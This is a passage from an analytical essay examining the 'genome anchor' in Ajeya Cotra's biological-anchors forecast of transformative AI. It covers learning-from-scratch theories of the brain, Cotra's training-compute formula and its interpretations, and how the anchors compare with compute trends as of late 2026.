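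In Byrnes's account, learning from scratch still involves innate learning rules, an innate large-scale layout and innate settings, such as how fast each region learns. The data can also come from the animal's own attempts. He imagines a bird born able to judge a good song but not to sing one, which finds the song by trial and error. Its song would be innate in the ordinary sense, even though a learning algorithm produced it. AlphaZero learns the same way, with its standard of success built in.

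Byrnes gives four lines of evidence for the hypothesis. The broadest is how well it explains what brains can do, which he leaves mostly to later posts in his series. The second is pattern separation, in which some circuits may scramble their inputs partly at random, so the circuits that receive the result have to learn what it means. The third is that every region of the cortex seems to run more or less the same algorithm, although some regions end up handling vision and others language or movement. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would easily explain this. Fourth, he cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond.

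None of this evidence is conclusive. Zador, too, points out that the wiring of the visual cortex resembles that of the auditory cortex, but he attributes this to the bottleneck, since a small genome has to reuse its wiring rules, so uniform tissue fits both accounts. Byrnes himself explains that evidence from newborns is hard to interpret. For decades researchers have disputed whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. Even a real ability might be learned, since a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds and some learning could begin in the womb. If the ability is innate, researchers still have to find out which part of the brain produces it.

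Zador and Byrnes therefore both accept innate behaviour and powerful learning, but they disagree about whether the cortex and associated regions contain useful, task-specific wiring before they have learned anything. The hippocampus, which belongs to the learning part of the brain in Byrnes's scheme, shows how hard it can be to tell their views apart. In rat pups, a map of space appears there the first time they explore outside the nest. For Zador, the map's scaffolding is innate and its content is learned. Byrnes could agree, because a layout and a learning rule that together form maps quickly are the kind of thing he expects the genome to supply. Useful output from the hippocampus before any exploration would be evidence against his view.

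Karpathy raised another difficulty, that much of what looks like learning in animals may be maturation. If genes continue to wire the brain after birth, an ability can appear late without depending on experience. Maturation could explain Blumberg and Adolph's finding about the first year. Showing that a region is useless at birth doesn't establish that experience makes it useful. To test that, researchers would have to vary the experience and see whether the ability changes.

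### How far a short learning rule can go

Experiments with artificial networks can at least show whether a short recipe is enough. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, gave simulated agents randomly connected networks and let evolution shape the learning rule. Each connection changes according to the activity x of the neuron before it and y of the neuron after it:

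change in weight = m × (A·x·y + B·x + C·y + D).

The number m turns learning up or down, as dopamine does in the brain. If every connection has its own A, B, C and D, the rule is longer than the list of weights. With 100 neurons on each side, there are 10,000 weights and 40,000 of these numbers. Wang and colleagues instead built each connection's values from numbers belonging to its two neurons, which reduces the total to 800.

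The agents had to find their way through random mazes they had never seen. In the hardest ones, a network with 1,300 inherited numbers did better than a standard memory network with more than 20,000. The first network's adjustable connections began as noise, so the agent had to learn each maze by exploring it. A short recipe can therefore beat a longer set of fixed weights when the task changes with every lifetime, and Zador's evolutionary argument also favours learning in that case. Mazes are much less varied than an animal's environment, however, and Medvid and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple bottleneck on learning rules led to poor performance.

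Medvid and colleagues' own results suggest that the wiring matters more. They grew 50,000 networks from random genomes and had each one balance a pole on a cart. More than 95% did badly, and letting their connections adapt during the task improved the score by an average of only 2 points out of 500, even with the best setting for each network. Networks that were already fairly good gained about 60 points. When the researchers doubled gravity in the middle of a run, learning helped the competent networks adjust. But the learning rule was simple, with just two settings, and the networks were tiny. A stronger learning algorithm in a larger network might depend much less on the initial wiring.

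A recipe also has to define success. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's page for its December 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone holds that the brain's "secret sauce" is its reward functions, not its architecture. On that view, the part of the genome worth finding is the part that specifies what the learner is rewarded for. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* endorses Byrnes's version of the idea, in which a mostly hardwired steering system sets the goals and reward signals for a learner that could learn almost anything.

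Karpathy gives rewards a smaller role. He thinks people use reinforcement learning (learning from reward) mainly for motor skills such as throwing a ball, and hardly at all for solving problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, because he predicts people, including himself, better when he assumes they do use it to solve problems. Both sides have little evidence. The foster experiment with deer mice doesn't settle the question, because a mouse could inherit a circuit for digging a particular tunnel or, like Byrnes's imaginary bird, a liking for tunnels of a certain shape.

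The recipe reading does not set a figure for how much the genome must specify. Byrnes thinks the cortex probably runs variations on one algorithm, but says that 50,000 quite different algorithms would still count as learning from scratch. If the whole genome were divided equally among them, with nothing left for the body, each would get 15 kilobytes, nearly twice the length of microgpt.

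## What follows for forecasts that use the genome as a parameter count

A short set of learning rules can train a brain of almost any size, just as changing one setting in nanochat's code gives a larger model. If the genome is a recipe, its length doesn't determine how many weights the brain has. Yet Cotra used that length as a parameter count in the genome anchor, one of six hypotheses in her 2020 forecast. She assumed that a transformative model would have only one parameter for each byte of the genome but would do roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. That gives the model 750 million parameters, less than half as many as GPT-2 has.

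She reasoned that evolution searched through compact genomes that grow into large brains, rather than through all possible large brains, and that human researchers might be able to do the same.

### From 750 million parameters to a training budget

Cotra estimates the computation needed for training with the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

FLOP are floating-point operations, such as one addition or one multiplication. F is the number of these operations the model performs per subjective second. The research organisation Epoch AI, in its summary of Cotra's report, defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that much data is three or four words. Cotra sets F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain.

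H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time it takes to get one training signal about whether a change helped. The last factor, K·P^α, is the number of such signals, or data points. P is the number of parameters, and K and α describe how the need for data grows with model size. This K is an ordinary scaling constant, unrelated to Kolmogorov complexity. With α at about 0.8, doubling the parameters raises the need for data by about 74%.

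For the genome anchor, H runs from one to 32 subjective years, because selection on a genome depends on how an animal's whole life turns out. Cotra spreads her probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, so the median is about 5.5 years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds. At that length, a single data point for a language model would be an episode of some 600 million words. According to Epoch AI, this sparse feedback is why Cotra's report has no short-horizon version of the genome anchor.

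Cotra's median for the anchor is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Working backwards,

3 × 10³³ / (10¹⁶ × 1.7 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.8 billion data points,

or a little over two per parameter. If each data point is a life, that is about 2% of the number of people who have ever lived.

Putting central values into the formula gives a higher figure than Cotra's median. With K = 1,700, which she uses in another example, the formula gives 1,700 × (7.5 × 10⁸)^0.8, or about 21 billion data points, and 3.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. The later rule of 20 data points per parameter gives 15 billion data points and 2.6 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Her median comes from combining whole probability distributions, so it need not equal the product of the middle values. Still, the factor of ten between her median and the central-value estimate suggests that none of these numbers is very precise.

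### Two interpretations and their problems

Cotra offers two interpretations of the hypothesis. Under the first, researchers could design an architecture with about 750 million parameters that becomes transformative after training, given two to five years of trying. She is "quite skeptical" of this. The model would perform about 13 million operations per parameter in each subjective second, whereas she estimates 0.1 to 1,000 for a normal neural network. A normal network's design assumes very little, so researchers can build one without understanding much about brains. Cutting its parameters by a factor of a million would be a big step back towards ordinary programming, where people have to know what they are writing.

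Cotra argues that if such architectures were easy to find, researchers would already use them, because they would save so much on training. She also sees very little evidence that gradient descent could search the space of such models. It might need far more data per parameter than it does for today's networks, or it might not work at all.

On the second interpretation, the network is an ordinary one with about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and the genome only limits how much of its training has to be long-horizon. Most skills, such as writing grammatical sentences, get quick feedback. Only the abilities that evolution had to select for over whole lifetimes would need data points that each span a lifetime, and all the information evolution accumulated about those abilities fits into the genome.

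Cotra's other medians give an idea of what this implies. For a network of this size trained only on short tasks, with a typical horizon of 32 seconds, her median is 10³¹ FLOP. That works out to about 3 × 10¹³ data points. Now add 1.8 billion lives of 5.5 years each. They make up 0.006% of the data points but more than 99% of the computation, and the average horizon becomes

(3 × 10¹³ × 32 + 1.8 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10⁸) / (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 10⁴ seconds,

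or just under three hours. This falls inside the range of 17 minutes to 12 days that Cotra uses for her medium-horizon neural network hypothesis. On the second interpretation, then, the genome anchor is more or less a special case of that hypothesis, with a biological argument for one particular horizon. Cotra finds it more convincing than the first, though she remains somewhat sceptical, and she gives the anchor as a whole a weight of 10%.

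### The mouse calculation

Cotra's main empirical objection uses mice, whose genome is about as long as the human one. She considers a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person, which takes about an hour of play. She guesses that it would need a brain somewhere between a bee's and a mouse's, running at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. An ordinary network of that kind would have about 3 billion parameters and cost some $200 million to train at 2020 prices. If only the parameters of a mouse genome had to be learned, at one data point each, training would take

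10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP,

or $2.7 million (Cotra prints $2.25 million). Companies could easily have paid that in 2020, and nobody had a model that learned complex new games within minutes. Cotra took this as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

The two estimates aren't directly comparable, however, because the $200 million estimate assumes about 22 data points per parameter and the genome estimate assumes one. Under her scaling formula, the ordinary network would cost about $230 million to train and the genome-sized one $77 million. AlphaStar, the StarCraft-playing system that she treats as the largest training run of 2019, cost around $1 million. The lack of a system that could learn games quickly in 2020 was therefore weak evidence against either hypothesis.

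Such models exist now. In 2023 DeepMind's Adaptive Agent team used reinforcement learning to train an agent on a huge variety of tasks in a simulated 3D world. The agent had only a few hundred million parameters, but it could work out the hidden rules of new tasks over a few attempts, about as fast as people did. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, and the model learned to translate into it about as well as a person who had studied the same material. By contrast, Cotra had mostly seen GPT-3 do tasks that a person would know how to do from the description alone.

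These results remove most of the mouse objection but give little support to the genome anchor. Gemini is a large conventional network that learned mainly by predicting the next token, with feedback at every step. If such training can produce the ability to learn quickly, there is less reason to think that ability requires data points lasting years. The Adaptive Agent is closer in size to the anchor, though its designers did not derive its parameter count from a genome. Neither case involves learning a job over several months, the kind of ability Cotra had in mind when she set the horizon.

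### Do data needs follow parameters or description length?

The genome anchor puts a description length into a formula that Cotra fitted to raw parameter counts. There is a respectable argument that description length is the right quantity. Suppose a learner is choosing among all recipes of L bits, of which there are at most 2^L. Call a recipe bad if it fails at least a fraction ε of tests. A bad recipe passes m independent tests with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). The expected number of bad recipes that survive is therefore less than 2^L × e^(−εm), and this drops below one when

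m > 0.69 × L / ε.

For the genome's 6 billion bits and a failure rate of 10%, about 42 billion tests are enough to identify a good recipe, if one exists. That is twice what Cotra's formula gives with K = 1,700. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights in the resulting brain. But it assumes that someone can check all 2^6,000,000,000 candidate recipes.

Raw parameter counts are a poor guide to how much data a network needs. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given loss, and networks trained in a random subspace adjust far fewer numbers than they have weights. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter describes how to split a compute budget between model size and data. Developers with more compute can usually increase both, so the two grow together, but this doesn't mean a larger model needs more data to reach the same performance.

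Even as a rule for budgets, the formula is shaky for long tasks. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, found that measured values of α differ widely, and the most careful measurement for language gives 1. The difference barely matters at the genome's size, but at 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, 20 data points per parameter is about nine times as many as Cotra's formula gives. The post tentatively concludes that nobody can use the formula in practice to estimate requirements for transformative AI, because horizons are hard to measure and developers can do most of the training on short tasks and only a little on long ones. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* gives more support to the formula's general form. In its reinforcement learning experiments, the power law held with a similar exponent, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. Nobody has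 measured that multiplier for tasks that take years.

Description length is therefore a better measure than parameter count of how much a learner has to find out, though parameter count is a better guide to what developers do. Converting between them requires choosing a number of bits per parameter. At 11 bits, the rate for losslessly compressed weights, the genome corresponds to about 550 million parameters. At one bit, the rate for Qiu and colleagues' codes, it corresponds to 6 billion. Cotra's choice of one byte per parameter is inside this range, across which the parameter count varies by a factor of only about 11.

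### The forecast under each reading

Suppose first that the genome is a set of outer-loop weights, meaning the numbers that evolution adjusted from one life to the next, whatever sort of brain they produced. The parameter count P then stays at 750 million, each data point is a life, and the median stays at 3 × 10³³. This estimate still assumes that training is far more efficient than natural selection. Cotra's evolution anchor, which adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, has a median of 10⁴¹, about 30 million times higher.

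Much of that advantage would have to come from gradients, which are hard to calculate through years of a model's own learning. Without gradients, a search that gained ten bits per generation, like the Atari genetic algorithm, would need 600 million generations of 1,000 lives each, and about 10³⁶ FLOP, to set 6 billion bits.

If the genome holds compressed weights, P stays at 750 million only for someone who knows the decoder. The decoder would have to turn 750 million numbers into about 3 × 10¹⁴ working weights, an expansion of 400,000 times. The highest ratio in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments was about 3,500. Running the decoder need not take much computation. A small network like theirs, with about 1,000 parameters, uses some 2,000 operations to produce each weight, so generating all of them would take as much computation as running the model for one minute. But nobody knows of a decoder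 whose possible outputs include a transformative model, and without one, researchers would have to train all 3 × 10¹⁴ weights directly. With lifelong data points, that is Cotra's long-horizon neural network hypothesis, which has a median of 10³⁸.

Compressed weights would at least shorten H for some abilities. Researchers could test whether a simulated newborn zebra runs within minutes, without waiting for it to grow up. H would stay long for the ability to learn over months, since the only way to test that is to let the animal learn.

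As a training recipe, the genome limits the length of the learning algorithm that researchers have to find, but it doesn't give a parameter count. Forecasters therefore have to use one of Cotra's other anchors, and the choice depends on how good the algorithm is.

The lifetime anchor applies if the learning algorithm is about as efficient as the brain's. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raises this a thousandfold, to about 10²⁷, partly because models need much more experience than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read GPT-3's training text. She then assigns less probability to amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020, reasoning that someone would have used them successfully, and this raises the median to about 10²⁸. The neural network anchors apply if the algorithms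 are those of 2020, and their medians run from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ depending on the horizon.

| Reading of the genome | What happens to P | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Outer-loop weights | Stays at 750 million | 3 × 10³³ |
| Compressed weights, decoder known | Stays at 750 million | 3 × 10³³ |
| Compressed weights, decoder unknown | Rises to about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10³⁸ |
| Recipe, with an algorithm as good as the brain's | The genome doesn't set it | 10²⁷ (10²⁸ after Cotra's adjustment) |
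| Recipe, with the algorithms of 2020 | The genome doesn't set it | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |

A defender of the anchor could reply that a computer might search for the recipe itself by running each candidate learning algorithm for a lifetime. The anchor's formula would then apply again, with P as the length of the part of the recipe that is still unknown. If that part were as long as nanochat's code, a third of a megabyte, the median would fall to about 6 × 10³⁰. But this stretches the formula well beyond the networks it came from. It also leaves out research, which is how people normally find learning algorithms such as gradient descent, and no formula converts the length of an algorithm into the years of research needed to think of it.

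### How much of the genome to count

Cotra acknowledges that a more careful estimate would account for what fraction of the genome matters for the brain. In her formula, that fraction makes little difference because the requirement grows only as P^0.8.

| Part of the genome counted | Parameters | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 750 million | 3 × 10³³ |
| One tenth | 75 million | 5 × 10³² |
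| Protein-coding DNA only (about 1.5%) | 11 million | 10³² |
| One thousandth | 750,000 | 10³¹ |

Discarding 90% of the genome lowers the estimate by a factor of six, and discarding 99.9% lowers it by a factor of 250, but the choice between readings can change it by a factor of 100 billion. Even if biologists determined exactly which base pairs build the brain, the forecast would therefore remain almost as uncertain as before.

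### The anchors in late 2026

Cotra combined the anchors with projections of how fast computation would become available, and got a median date of about 2050. Scott Alexander reassessed her forecast on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, when most forecasts had moved to much earlier dates. He attributes her late date mainly to her estimate of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers train an equally good model with less computation. She had expected about 30% a year, and the actual figure was closer to 200%.

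Cotra's estimate relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that by 2019 developers needed 44 times less computation than in 2012 to match AlexNet, an influential early network. Later research showed that progress looks much slower on an easy task like that one than at the frontier. Cotra had said that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic progress. According to the review, it grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's forecast implied 3.6-fold growth. The table shows when effective compute would reach each median, starting from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP in 2020, if growth never slowed.

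| Anchor | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Year reached at 3.6× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁷ | 5% | 2027 | 2024 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

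The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all the anchors are too low. Cotra's own dates are later than those in the 3.6× column because she expected spending, chip prices and algorithms to approach limits.

Alexander concludes that the choice of anchor mattered little. The highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, and keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. The genome anchor in particular matters little, because it has a small weight and a median close to the middle of the range. The choice matters more to someone who has to pick one reading of the genome, since moving from the lifetime anchor to the long-horizon one delays the date by 11 years even at the faster rate of growth.

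The largest training runs are well short of the genome anchor. Developers rarely publish the size of their runs, but the supply of chips gives a rough upper limit. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, matched the computing power of 2 million NVIDIA H100s. At 400 trillion useful operations per second each, that many H100s could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The growth rates in Alexander's review imply 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of late 2026. Algorithmic progress makes that equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. This exceeds both versions of the lifetime median, but the short-horizon median is about 25 times larger and the genome anchor's median about 7,500 times larger.

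The strongest models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In February, by Alexander's account, models were only just approaching that length. Their training included nothing like billions of episodes that each last for years. The world economy is not yet growing ten times as fast as before, which was Cotra's standard for transformative AI, so her higher anchors could still be right. But the models' progress makes it less plausible that long-horizon abilities require long-horizon data points, and the genome anchor depends on that assumption more than on the size of the genome.

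Alexander considers the shortest horizon ruled out, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are still not transformative. That seems to confuse how long a task takes with how long a model waits for feedback in training. Under Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis, a model trained on quick feedback could still learn to handle long tasks, and effective compute has not yet reached the median compute requirement under that hypothesis.

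Another objection concerns F, which the genome anchor shares with the neural network anchors. *Open Thread 422*, a later post on the same blog, credits it to a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra estimated how far AI falls short of the brain's efficiency partly by comparing other machines with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020.

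Errors in the anchors can carry over into later forecasts. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) points out that two later forecasting models, Tom Davidson's and Epoch AI's GATE, kept the original report's method of setting the training requirement and added the effect of AI on AI research. When a later analyst put updated growth figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved to 2030, but that update doesn't show that the training requirement was right.

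### The genome as a rough bound

Some defenders of the anchors treat them as bounds rather than precise estimates. Holden Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of the criticisms. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks, and he accepts that the method leaves out obstacles such as a lack of suitable training environments. He uses the anchors to judge which forecasts would be surprising. If developers could afford even the most expensive training runs the anchors describe, and had spent decades working on everything else, it would need some explanation if no one had built transformative AI. From this he infers a probability of at least 10% that it will be built by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100.

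The human genome fits in 750 megabytes, so whatever a newborn inherits through its DNA, including any readiness to recognise faces or learn a language, can be described in at most that much space, given the egg. Olmo 3 32B's training text takes up about 2,800 times as much, even after compression. So if an untrained network lacks something that evolution gave to babies, the missing part has a short description.

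A short description may still take enormous computation to find. Getting from 750 megabytes to 3 × 10³³ FLOP requires assuming that a search can determine the genome's contents using about two simulated lifetimes per byte. If that is roughly right, the genome anchor is a soft upper bound on the compute needed to repeat evolution's work on learning, far below the evolution anchor's 10⁴¹ FLOP. It can't serve as a lower bound, because researchers might write down a good learning algorithm without simulating any lifetimes.
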